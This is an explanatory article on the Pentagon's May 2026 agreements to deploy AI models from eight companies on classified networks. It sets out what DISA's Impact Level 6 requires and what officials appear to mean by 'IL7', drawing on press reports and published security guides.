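# Impact Level 6 and 7 networks in the Pentagon's May 2026 AI agreements

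## What did the Pentagon announce in May 2026?

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with technology companies to run their artificial intelligence (AI) on its classified computer networks. The products include large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Officials said the AI would run in Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) environments. IL6 is a grade for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret, and IL7 is a semi-official name for environments above Secret. The department did not explain either label in its announcement.

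### The announcement

The first version of the press release, issued on a Friday morning, listed seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Hours later, the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, posted on X that Oracle had joined them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The version now on the War Department's website, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight. Press accounts differ mostly because of this change. Finley and O'Brien (2026) reported seven companies in the Associated Press's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, as did Washington Technology in *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* gives the updated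 count of eight. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, gives a figure that matches neither version.

The department described all eight as "frontier" AI companies, which is generous, since the industry uses that word for makers of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models) build such models and keep them proprietary. Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, and Reflection is a startup that Nvidia backs; both make open models, which other people can download and run. Michael called Microsoft and Amazon "infrastructure companies", meaning that they mainly bring data centers. Oracle fits that description too. In its statement that day, Oracle (2026) offered the department the means to "build, deploy, and scale any model" and named no model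 of its own.

The War Department described the commitment in one sentence, saying the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities on both IL6 and IL7 environments". "Resources" could mean a copy of a model, data center space, engineers with clearances, or some mixture, and presumably means different things for Nvidia and Oracle. The sentence is in the future tense, so officials promised work toward deployment but did not report a running system. According to the release, 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, but that platform handles unclassified work.

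The department gave no dates, prices or model names, and it published no contract texts. The release's only condition on use is the phrase "lawful operational use". Waters (2026) observed in *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships With Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Others* that the Pentagon did not specify what it would use the systems for. Reporters supplied a few of the missing details. The technology site TechSpot, for instance, wrote that Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, a name that does not appear in the release.

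It is also unclear how complete the agreements were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing details, yet the same article describes the AI of all eight as "now approved" for the classified networks. DefenseScoop's reporter could not establish whether every company had full authorization yet, and the department's spokespeople did not answer the question. DefenseScoop's caution seems right. Under the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) rulebook for cloud services up to Secret, the department approves a particular service, not the company that sells it, so a list of eight companies doesn't show which products are approved.

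Not all the deals were new. OpenAI told Finley and O'Brien that its part of the announcement was the agreement it had made public about two months earlier. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February, describes that agreement. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google had amended its existing Pentagon contract on the Monday of the week of the announcement. Microsoft and Amazon have worked in classified environments for years, and Finley and O'Brien could not tell whether the new agreements changed much for them. Nvidia and Reflection were newcomers. The release left out Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks.

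A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has since produced some of the missing paperwork. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of these records, many of them heavily redacted. The records cover agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for the military. Only one of the documents, a partly redacted 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract, deals with deployment on classified networks. As of September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

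Even the text of the signed OpenAI contract is not settled. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that an earlier version was the signed text, then withdrew the confirmation and promised to provide the correct version later. Quotations from "the OpenAI contract" therefore need to identify which document they come from.

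There is better evidence that at least some of the models went into use. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that military users of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence data and managing targeting, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This is one official's account of a program he runs, and it covers two of the eight companies.

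### Classified information and the networks that carry it

The United States has three levels of classification. *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009) distinguishes them by the damage to national security that an unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause". The official who classifies a document must be able to identify or describe that damage, and if there is significant doubt about the right level, the lower one applies. The table pairs each level with the Defense Department's main network for handling it.

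| Level | Damage expected from disclosure | Main network |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Below the threshold for classification | NIPRNet |
| Confidential | Damage | SIPRNet |
| Secret | Serious damage | SIPRNet |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | JWICS |

Under the order, a person may open a file only with a favorable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the information. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine maintenance has no right to read Top Secret reports about a foreign leader's health.

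Compartmented information is classified information that only people admitted to a named program or source may see, whatever their clearance. The order allows only three terms for classified information, so compartmented information is not a fourth level above Top Secret, although people often talk as if it were. The order also allows "special access programs", which a few senior officials may create if a law requires it, or if they find that the threat to particular information is exceptional and that the usual access rules for its level will not protect it. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For programs that protect intelligence sources and methods, the Director of National Intelligence decides whether to create them.

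Two other rules in the order matter for software that reads and summarizes documents. People who extract from or summarize classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, so an analyst who has a language model condense a Secret report ends up with a Secret summary. A collection of unclassified items can also become classified if combining them reveals a connection that the separate items did not. Obama wrote these rules for people handling documents, before chatbots could summarize them, but nothing in the rules suggests that using a machine would change the summary's classification.

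The department uses different networks for information at different levels. NIPRNet, the Non-Secure Internet Protocol Router Network, carries everyday unclassified traffic and connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information up to Secret, and the military uses it for much of the planning and running of operations. DISA's deputy director, Christopher Barnhurst, spoke of the fight being "fought on SIPRNet" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*). Defense and intelligence agencies use JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, for Top Secret and compartmented material.

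SIPRNet and JWICS are both closed networks, which means the government keeps them apart from the public internet and controls the few points where data can enter or leave. A person who works at all three levels may well have three computers under the desk, or a switch that moves one screen and keyboard between them.

### Why the model has to go to the files

Most people use AI models through a cloud service. A cloud provider owns a large pool of computers and lets customers use a share of it over a network, on demand. DISA sorts these services into three types by how much the provider supplies. Infrastructure as a service provides only computing and storage, platform as a service adds an environment for building programs, and software as a service provides a finished application, such as a web chatbot. Hardware that an organization buys and assembles for its own use is not a cloud service,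 even if it fills a data center.

The chatbot runs on a trained model, which consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and the result is a set of files that someone can copy to other computers. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. The software splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers, and runs a long series of calculations with the weights to produce a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculations until the answer is complete.

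A model's weights do not change during inference. When a model reads a Secret document, the text stays in its working memory and in any logs the operators keep, but the model does not learn it in any lasting way unless someone later uses it for training. Inference still needs considerable hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive but exceeds the memory of a typical AI chip, so each copy of the model needs several chips to run.

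Suppose an officer asks the public version of ChatGPT to summarize a Secret report. The text would travel over the internet to the provider's data center, where the model's weights are. Encryption would protect it on the way, but the provider's computers ordinarily have to process the readable text. The report would then be on machines not authorized to hold it, controlled by staff who may have neither a clearance nor a need to know. The order that Obama signed requires agencies to keep unauthorized people out of any computer system that processes classified information, and it forbids removing such information from official premises without permission. Security staff would treat this as a data spill, which means that classified material has reached a system not authorized for it.

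The officer could not do this from a SIPRNet terminal, because it has no route to the public website. The greater danger is that someone retypes a paragraph from the terminal on the unclassified machine next to it.

The solution is to bring the model to the files. Engineers copy the weights into a data center that belongs to the closed network and run inference there, so neither the question nor the answer leaves the network. To the user, this can look just like the public chatbot. It can also still be a cloud service, which often causes confusion. When OpenAI calls its classified deployment "cloud-only", it is contrasting the deployment with "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field that would run a model on board. The phrase does not imply a connection to the public internet.

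### Impact Levels

The department assigns each cloud service an Impact Level based on how sensitive its information is and how much harm would result if that information were disclosed, corrupted or made unavailable. The levels in use are 2, 4, 5 and 6, and only Level 6 covers classified information.

An Impact Level is a property of a cloud service, while SIPRNet and JWICS are networks. A Level 6 service connects to SIPRNet, but SIPRNet also carries many systems that are not cloud services and have no Impact Level. Officials conflated the two when they wrote of "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments", and the German broadcaster DW went further, reporting that the classified networks are themselves "known as Impact Levels". The Washington Examiner's description, "security classifications for cloud computing systems", was closer, though strictly speaking classifications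 apply to information rather than to the systems.

Readers can work out what the phrase means for Level 6 by looking up the published rules. Level 7 is harder because DISA leaves missions above Secret to other policies, and even Oracle, one of the companies in the announcement, seems not to use the term. It listed its government cloud regions as IL2, IL4, IL5, IL6, "Top Secret" and "Special Access Programs".

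"The model is on IL6" might mean that a particular cloud service has the department's approval to hold Secret data, or that people on SIPRNet can use the model. A service can have the approval for months before any unit has access. In its 1 May release, the department did not name any of the eight companies as having either the approval or users on SIPRNet.

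## What does Impact Level 6 require?

To run a model at Level 6, a company must meet the requirements in the provider guide that DISA issued on 30 January 2025. The guide covers all kinds of cloud services, and none of its requirements is specific to AI. They deal with a service's building, hardware, staff and network connections, so a model that gives poor answers could still run in a fully compliant service.

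The department has changed the rules at least once since then. In September 2025 it barred technology vendors from using China-based staff on its systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The revised guide allows only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud systems, and requires "digital escorts", the US-based staff who supervise foreign engineers, to be technically competent. The department acted after ProPublica found that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain government systems for nearly a decade, under escorts who often lacked the expertise to supervise them. A later law effectively codified the ban, ProPublica reported.

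The change probably makes little difference at Level 6, where the January text already required US citizens. But the January text is no longer the latest, so a company preparing a bid would need to check each requirement against the current release. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a checklist for the department's own cloud customers, also came out in a new release that August.

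### The scale

The four Impact Levels differ in the information they cover and in their security baselines. Levels 4 and 5 share a network and a rule on who may work for the provider, while Levels 2 and 6 each have their own network and rule. The table shows the levels as they stood in January 2025.

| Level | Information | Security baseline | Usual access | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
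| 2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | FedRAMP Moderate | Internet | Any nationality |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified | FedRAMP Moderate plus department additions | NIPRNet | US citizens, nationals and "US persons" |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled unclassified; unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus department additions | NIPRNet | US citizens, nationals and "US persons" |
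| 6 | Classified up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus department additions and a classified overlay | SIPRNet | US citizens only |

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, such as health records or export-controlled technical data. National security systems are government systems for intelligence, command of forces and similar work. "US persons" include permanent residents. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government-wide scheme for checking the security of cloud services, with its own baselines, including Moderate and High. The phrase "FedRAMP Impact Level 6" is sometimes used, but it is a mistake because Impact Levels belong only to the Defense Department.

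Levels 1 and 3 are missing because DISA's *Department of Defense (DoD) Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2015) merged them into other levels of the earlier, six-level Cloud Security Model. Level 1, for public information, became part of Level 2, and Level 3, for the less sensitive controlled information, became part of Level 4. The guide kept the old numbers so that the remaining levels would match earlier documents. It also allowed a service to hold information from lower levels, which is useful for AI work because an analyst may well want a model to read a Secret report alongside unclassified news.

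Levels 5 and 6 both start from FedRAMP High and assume that a loss of confidentiality or integrity would do serious harm. They differ mainly in their connections. A commercial Level 5 service can have a private link to NIPRNet while other customers reach it over the internet, provided the company can show that no path leads from the internet through the service into NIPRNet. A Level 6 service must be a closed environment with no commercial customers. A provider with a Level 5 service therefore has to build another copy on separate hardware in an approved facility, and find people with security clearances to run it, because tightening the existing service's settings isn't enough. DISA expects that copy to be identical or nearly identical to the commercial product, but does not count it as "commercially available", because only a company with a federal contract may provide it.

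### The security baseline

The baseline is a long list of individual security requirements, called controls. For example, an administrator's account at Level 6 locks after five failed login attempts with a SIPRNet token, the hardware credential for that network, and stays locked until another administrator releases it. At the lower levels the limit is three attempts. DISA does not explain why the limit is higher for Secret systems, but an attacker would presumably need to steal the token before making an attempt.

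An assessor builds the list of Level 6 controls in three layers, starting with the FedRAMP High baseline. The second layer is FedRAMP+, the department's additions to that baseline. They exist because the department, unlike most of the government, must categorize its systems under CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems. The third layer is the committee's Classified Information Overlay, a package of changes for systems that handle classified information. Where the overlay's values conflict with those in the guide, the overlay's values apply. The provider is responsible for some of the controls and the military customer for the rest.

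The resulting category is often written "H-H-x", which means high confidentiality, high integrity and no fixed level of availability. Assessors check availability only against the FedRAMP baseline, and a customer who needs more has to put it in the contract. The Level 6 label is therefore weak evidence that a model will be running when a headquarters needs it during an operation.

Older descriptions of Level 6 give a different baseline. In 2015 DISA lowered the baseline for every level from high to moderate confidentiality and integrity, to match most of the systems the department expected to move to commercial clouds. FedRAMP had no High baseline yet. Customers with more demanding systems had to use the department's own facilities or pay for extra protection. Level 6 then required the FedRAMP Moderate baseline plus 44 controls, with another 98 from the classified overlay. Those counts are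 out of date because both the baseline and the catalog of controls have changed. Counting the rows in the 2025 guide's appendix of control settings would not give the current numbers, because the appendix is expressly incomplete.

Providers already at Level 5 or 6 had until the end of 2025 to move to the revised controls. Any Level 6 service in use by the May 2026 announcement should therefore have met the High baseline, although the department has not published results for individual services. Company documentation can be out of date. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* still describes Level 6 as suitable for information up to moderate confidentiality and integrity, but also reports that Azure Government Secret is approved at the high level for both.

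The provider normally hires an independent assessor from an accredited list to check the controls. If the service runs in a company facility, DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears contractors and their buildings, then validate the assessor's report together. This leads to a provisional authorization, the department's finding that the service may host its data.

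The checks continue afterwards, with monthly vulnerability scans and a yearly assessment. The provider has 30 days to deal with a high or critical vulnerability and 90 days for a moderate one, unless the department approves an exception. At Level 6, the department may also run its own penetration tests, in which it attacks the service from inside or outside, at any time and in coordination with the provider. These tests can find mistakes that a review of documents would miss.

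Providers must also submit a plan for keeping counterfeit or malicious components and software out of the service. This requirement clearly covers servers and operating systems. DISA does not mention a model's weights, and how the requirement applies to them is less clear because nobody can inspect them line by line like ordinary program code.

### Hardware and neighbors

Cloud providers save money by putting many customers on the same machines. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual ones, and each customer sees only its own. This is called logical separation, and it depends on the hypervisor and the access rules working correctly. With physical separation, the customers' data is on different machines.

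Level 6 allows Defense Department missions to share hardware with each other and with other federal agencies, as long as they are logically separated. Everyone else, including state and local governments, must be on physically separate hardware. An Army planning staff and the State Department could therefore share a server, and presumably the AI chips running a single copy of a model. A bank or a state police force would need separate hardware.

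DISA gives technical and legal reasons for caution about shared machines. A flaw in the virtualization software, or in the systems the provider uses to manage the service, could expose one customer's data to another. Police with a warrant for another customer's data could also seize a disk that holds the department's data. The remaining risk between federal tenants at Level 6 is smaller, because a leak would usually expose Secret information to people who have a clearance but no need to know. That would still be a security failure, and a customer with especially sensitive work might reasonably ask for its own machines.

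At Level 6, the whole infrastructure must be dedicated to government work, including the systems the provider uses to manage it. It must be in a facility approved for information at least as sensitive as anything the service holds. The separation rules also cover the physical space, which they do not at lower levels. The rule for Level 5 is less settled. One passage of the guide permits logical separation from customers outside the Defense Department, while another requires physical separation from everyone outside the federal government, with a note that the section is under review.

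### Jurisdiction and ownership of the data

All data that a provider stores or processes for the department must be in a facility under the exclusive legal jurisdiction of the United States, to prevent a foreign government from seizing it. This covers the 50 states, the District of Columbia, US outlying areas such as Guam, and the department's own premises. An American base overseas may qualify, depending on the agreement with the host country. The provider must keep an up-to-date list of every physical location where the data could be. It may keep data outside these areas only if the responsible official authorizes this and the contracting officer confirms it in writing.

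At all impact levels, DISA's rules give the provider no rights to the department's data, including any information that the department's users place or create in the service, unless the contract provides otherwise. The provider may use the data only as the contract specifies and must not "data mine" files, databases or communications for other purposes.

For a chatbot, this almost certainly means that the department owns the documents and questions a user submits, and that a company may not train its next model on them unless the contract permits it. The department probably owns the answers too, though the rule covers information that users create, and DISA did not write it with text generators in mind. A contract could grant rights that the general rule withholds, and the public has seen very little of the contracts for classified work.

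The company keeps ownership of some records about how customers use the service, such as logs for billing, capacity planning and detecting malicious activity. These would seem to include a record that an officer sent 4,000 tokens at noon. They would not, on any natural reading, include a log containing the text of the officer's question, but a careful customer would settle the point in the contract.

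Encryption supports the ownership rule. Customers at every level must be able to encrypt their stored data with keys that only the department controls. Without the key, the provider's employees can't read the files on its disks. This protection is limited for AI, because a model has to work on readable text. The encryption requirement for finished applications covers data that the service keeps, but exempts data that it processes in real time and then discards. A saved chat history would have to be encrypted on disk, but a question in the model's working memory would not. The company's administrators could in principle read that question, which is one reason the rules restrict who can be an administrator.

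### The staff

Every employee of the provider who can reach a Level 6 system, or the information on it, must be a US citizen. A permanent resident who works on a Level 5 service therefore can't work on the Level 6 copy. The minimum background check is a Tier 3 investigation, which supports a Secret clearance. People whose work could affect the whole government or operations worldwide need a Tier 5 investigation, which supports a Top Secret clearance. Many providers give administrators only the privileges a task requires, and only until the task is done. Under that arrangement, a person with a Tier 3 investigation may do the wider-impact work if the supervising administrator has a Tier 5.

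Each provider also needs at least five people with Tier 5 investigations "to conduct higher level meetings with the government". DISA does not elaborate, but presumably officials sometimes need to warn a provider about a threat to its service when the intelligence about that threat is Top Secret.

To qualify for Level 6, a company must have clearances for the people who will manage the service, up to and including top corporate management, or show that it can obtain them. Cleaners and repair workers who enter the server rooms need a Tier 3 investigation or an escort, even if they don't use the computers. If the equipment is in a shared room that requires a higher level of vetting, the higher level applies. Commercial providers at Level 6 must also meet the department's training and certification standards for cybersecurity staff. DISA exempts commercial providers at the lower levels because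 it would be hard to make a company change how it hires and trains people who also serve other customers.

These rules can keep the engineer who knows an AI company's model best from working on the copy that runs at Level 6. A foreign researcher could help train the model, but could not log in to the Level 6 service to find out why the model was behaving oddly. The company has to hire or clear Americans who can do that work, or rely on a cloud provider that already employs them.

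### A request from a SIPRNet terminal

A logistics officer who wants a model to summarize a Secret report on fuel stocks would insert a hardware token at a SIPRNet terminal and open a web address ending in smil.mil, the SIPRNet counterpart of the military's public .mil addresses. Directory servers inside SIPRNet translate the name into the network address of the model's service. The service has a SIPRNet address because, for network purposes, it is part of SIPRNet, even if a company runs it.

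The request then passes through an internal cloud access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring devices between the network and the cloud service. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) requires one for every SIPRNet connection to a cloud service. If the service is in a company's facility rather than a military data center, the request then travels over an extension of the Defense Information Systems Network, the department's long-distance network, which includes SIPRNet. Outside the government's boundary, the extension can use the lines of ordinary telephone and internet carriers. The traffic is encrypted with algorithms that the National Security Agency has selected to protect national security systems, so the carrier cannot read it.

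At the other end, the service checks the certificate on the officer's token and confirms that it has not been revoked. It then passes the text to the model, which summarizes it inside the enclave, the closed section of the network that contains the service. The summary returns by the same route. The model never consults the public internet. A commercial chatbot that depends on web search, or on another company's service to check its answers, would lose those features at Level 6 unless the provider rebuilt them inside the enclave.

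The access point is meant to protect SIPRNet from the cloud service. Its firewall lets in replies to requests from the network, but by default it blocks traffic that the service starts. This would make it harder for an intruder who took over the service to reach the rest of SIPRNet. DISA says the access point does not protect the application in the cloud, which needs its own defenses.

This default matters for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. An agent in the cloud service might need to connect to a database elsewhere on SIPRNet, and the firewall would block it unless someone had authorized that traffic to that destination. The problem does not arise if the database is in the same enclave, or if a program on the user's side fetches the documents and sends them with the question. Engineers will probably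 prefer those designs where they can, and each exception they request instead makes the default less protective.

Senior officials can connect to SIPRNet from the public internet with special travel kits, so the network is less isolated than "closed" may suggest. The kits use the same strong encryption and enter through approved gateways.

### An administrator's path

Cloud engineers distinguish between the user plane, also called the data plane, which carries users' requests, and the management plane. Administrators use the management plane's connections and tools to start machines, change settings, install software and watch for faults. An attacker who controls the management plane may be able to control everything else, so the Level 6 rules for it are strict.

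If the model begins to answer slowly, an administrator has to find out why. In a commercial cloud service, even one that the department uses at Level 4 or 5, the administrator might work from the provider's ordinary operations center. DISA acknowledges that the service's management plane may connect to the provider's corporate network, that either may connect to the internet, and that both may extend around the world. This is normal and efficient, because the provider can hand the night shift to a team in another time zone and have the same people look after thousands of customers.

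At Level 6 that connection would join a Secret network to the company's email and, through it, to the internet, so administrators must use a workstation on a dedicated Secret network. Administrators in the same place as the equipment can connect directly over a local Secret network. Those managing equipment at a military site from the company's premises need an extension of SIPRNet or a department-approved encrypted tunnel that begins in a management center built for Secret work. If both the service and its administrators are at company sites, the company needs dedicated Secret infrastructure for both. In every case, administrators log in with a SIPRNet token, and the system keeps an audit record of each management action.

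The ordinary operations center therefore has the wrong network connections, and quite possibly the wrong people. The provider has to duplicate it with separate screens and monitoring tools, and with enough cleared citizens to cover nights and holidays. Those people can't paste an error message into a company chat channel to ask for help, because the message might contain classified information. They have to report security incidents by SIPRNet email or by secure telephone or fax, and the first report is due within an hour of deciding that an incident is reportable.

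Military customers have their own management plane, which they use for tasks such as creating user accounts and setting up virtual machines. At Level 6, this management traffic also runs over SIPRNet, with an additional layer of encryption because not everyone on a Secret network has a need to know how a particular mission has arranged its systems.

### Why the service can be in a company's building

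A closed military network can extend beyond military bases, because the department counts a site as "on-premises" if it is on property that the department owns or controls. That includes space that it leases in a commercial building and runs under its own security rules. DISA gives the example of a shipping container full of a cloud company's servers, parked beside a military data center and connected to its network.

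Even a building the company controls can be "virtually on-premises". The department extends its network to the equipment and treats the space around it as if it were inside the base fence. The servers and everything used to manage them must be dedicated to the department and separate from the rest of the data center. They need their own cage or room, or at least locked cabinets with non-removable sides. An automatic system must check a token or a biometric, such as a fingerprint, at the entrance and record who comes and goes. Cameras and intrusion alarms monitor the space from outside, and DISA strongly recommends that the department run its own motion-activated cameras inside.

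Beyond these general conditions, a Level 6 facility needs approval for classified work, which may bring further physical protections, and the closed SIPRNet connection. Once it meets these requirements, who owns the building matters much less than who can enter the room and what the cables connect to. Microsoft, for example, says Azure Government Secret has three accredited regions more than 500 miles apart, with a direct connection to SIPRNet and cleared US citizens operating the service. The distance is meant to prevent one disaster from disabling all three regions.

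Getting a building approved is a practical obstacle for newcomers. A company's facility can't be cleared until the company has a contract that requires access to classified information. The contract produces a form, the DD-254, which DCSA needs to begin the clearance. DISA acknowledges that a provider without an existing Level 6 service can't obtain Level 6 approval before it wins a contract, unless other classified work has already put its equipment in a cleared facility. Established cloud companies often have such a facility, but a young AI developer probably doesn't. It may find it much quicker to place its model in another company's Level 6 service, although its own application would still need an assessment there.

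## What is Impact Level 7, and who sets its rules?

No published Defense Department cloud guide defines Impact Level 7, and DISA's scale stops at Level 6. People who write "IL7" generally mean a cloud environment for information above Secret. Such environments exist under other names, and most of their rules come from the Director of National Intelligence and the offices that run special access programs.

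### Where the published scale stops

DISA writes in the introduction to its 2025 guide for providers that "Missions above SECRET must follow existing applicable DOD policies" and that the guide does not cover them. Its companion guide for the department's own cloud customers, issued the same day, has almost the same sentence. Neither introduction names the policies.

DISA has excluded missions above Secret from its cloud guide for more than a decade. Its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2015), issued that January, does so in nearly the same words. The guide's definition of Level 6, which also appears in Public Intelligence's *DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG) Version 1* (2015), leaves services for higher levels, "to include compartmented information", to other policies. The definition says Level 6 is for Secret information "at this time", but the 2025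 guide repeats that phrase, so it probably doesn't mean DISA is about to raise the limit.

The law blog Inside Government Contracts (2015) reports that DISA's model of March 2014 had six levels, with Level 6 at the top. Levels 1 and 3 are now missing, but Level 7 also does not come from that older scheme.

DISA came closest to describing anything above Level 6 in a section it later deleted. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016) gives the section's heading as "Beyond Level 6: CSOs [cloud service offerings] for Classified Information above SECRET". DISA removed the section from the final March 2016 release "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy". The January 2015 guide's table of contents does not list the section, so DISA presumably added it in the draft dated 23 June 2015. The revision history does not include the section's text.

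The best public clue to the deleted section's content is a summary of the draft that the blog Inside Government Contracts published after DISA released the draft for comment that July. According to the summary, there were four Impact Levels, and information above Secret was outside the guide's scope and would remain under other policies. The deleted section, whose heading did not include the words "Level 7", therefore probably sent readers elsewhere instead of setting its own requirements, though a summary is weak evidence for what a missing page contained.

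The final version of DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) was more helpful than the guides before and after it. It required missions above Secret to follow the policies of both the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community, the group of US intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the department. It also said that the community already offered approved cloud services above Secret, and gave an email address for more information. The 2025 introductions mention only the department's policies. The omission probably changes little, because the Director of National Intelligence's authority over compartmented intelligence does not depend on a DISA guide.

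### How people use the label

Department officials use "IL7" as if it were the next step on DISA's scale, both in the War Department's May 2026 release and elsewhere. In an interview in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, said he wanted to modernize GenAI.mil "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7". According to the article, the department plans to offer models at all classification levels.

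This is the best available evidence of what officials mean by IL7. Level 5 covers unclassified work and Level 6 covers everything up to Secret, so if the three labels cover all classification levels, IL7 must include Top Secret. Mapes also talked about giving the tools to anybody with a Common Access Card, the department's standard identity card. Many cardholders have no Top Secret clearance, so that remark must describe the platform as a whole, not its IL7 version.

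Journalists had to define IL7 themselves. Federal News Network and the trade publication MeriTalk described it in terms of restricted data, while DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense described it in terms of classification. The table compares their wording.

| Source | Description of IL7 | What the words would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Federal News Network | "highly restricted data" | Unclear; the phrase does not mention classification |
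| MeriTalk | "highly restricted classified data" | Classified information with extra limits on access, possibly at any level |
| DefenseScoop | "top secret, highly sensitive, or critical national security information" | Top Secret and an open-ended remainder |
| Breaking Defense | "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems" | Top Secret, or perhaps only the most closely held programs |

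The word "restricted" is confusing here because Restricted Data is a legal term for information about nuclear weapons under the Atomic Energy Act. DISA's 2015 definition allowed such data at Level 6 if it was no higher than Secret. DefenseScoop's version is the most informative of the four because it names a classification level. Breaking Defense was right to call "Impact Level 7" semi-official, but its phrase "the most highly classified systems" could suggest a handful of secret programs, when the department may only mean its general Top Secret network. Thousands of intelligence analysts could use a model on that network, while a secret program might have only a few hundred members.

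DISA already allows information up to Secret at IL6. A second level for the same information would serve little purpose, so it would also be a mistake to read IL6 and IL7 as two grades of Secret.

Members of Congress have said little about the IL7 label. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) repeated it in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 6 July. In the letter's ten numbered questions, she requested the full contract language but did not ask what information IL7 covers.

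Companies that sell cloud services for this work tend to name the classification instead, as Oracle did in its list of regions. When Google Cloud announced an IL6 authorization for Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run on their own premises, it said the product already had a "Top Secret authorization".

The order of Google's approvals suggests that Top Secret is not Level 7 on the Impact Level scale. Under DISA's rules, a service that passes assessment at one Impact Level is automatically authorized for all the lower ones, so a Level 7 approval should have included Level 6. Google Distributed Cloud was approved for Top Secret first and received its IL6 authorization later, separately. This is not conclusive, because the IL6 announcement also covered a newer piece of hardware that may have needed its own assessment. But it fits the published rules, which treat Level 6 and Top Secret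 as separate systems of approval.

### Who sets the rules above Secret

The rules depend on the kind of information a system holds. Security officials call Top Secret information "collateral" when it does not belong to any compartment or special program. Collateral information stays under the department's general policies, such as Instruction 8510.01, which covers all department technology that handles department information. A system for collateral Top Secret information therefore goes through the same kind of risk review as a Secret one. But much Top Secret work uses intelligence reports, which often make the rules for compartments apply.

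**Systems that hold compartmented intelligence.** Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008, governs how intelligence agencies decide whether a computer system is safe enough to run. It has no Impact Levels. Under the older policy, officials sorted systems into fixed protection levels, each with its own requirements, but Directive 503 replaced this with risk management. The head of each agency appoints authorizing officials, who weigh a system's remaining risk against the mission's need for it and decide whether to accept that risk.

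Directive 503 also encourages agencies to reuse one another's security assessments. If one agency has tested a company's model service, a second agency should not normally have to repeat every test, although its own official still has to accept the risk. The directive relies on national standards that the Defense Department also uses, including the catalog of security controls that Level 6 is based on, so a company with a Level 6 service would probably find many of the technical requirements familiar. But it would have to satisfy different officials, find staff with higher clearances, and use different rooms.

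**Secure rooms.** Intelligence Community Directive 705 (2010) requires agencies to store, process and discuss compartmented intelligence in an accredited room or building called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The accompanying technical specifications are public and cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, soundproofing and electronic signals that might leak from equipment. People normally leave their phones outside. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) accredits most of the Defense Department's SCIFs, including those of its contractors.

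For an AI service, this rule means that both the servers running the model and the analyst using it must be in accredited spaces. A headquarters might have SIPRNet terminals in ordinary locked offices but only one SCIF, so its staff would have to walk to the SCIF to use the compartmented version of the model. This could limit everyday use more than any shortage of computing power.

**Special access programs.** The department's main rules for these programs are in DoD Manual 5205.07, which covers general security, personnel, rooms and document markings. The Joint Special Access Program Implementation Guide adapts the national catalog of security controls to the programs' computer systems. To join a program, a person needs a nomination, approval from an official with authority over access, a briefing and a signed agreement. The program keeps a list of everyone it has admitted. Some programs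 are "unacknowledged", meaning their existence is classified, so the public could not expect to learn that one had begun to use a commercial model.

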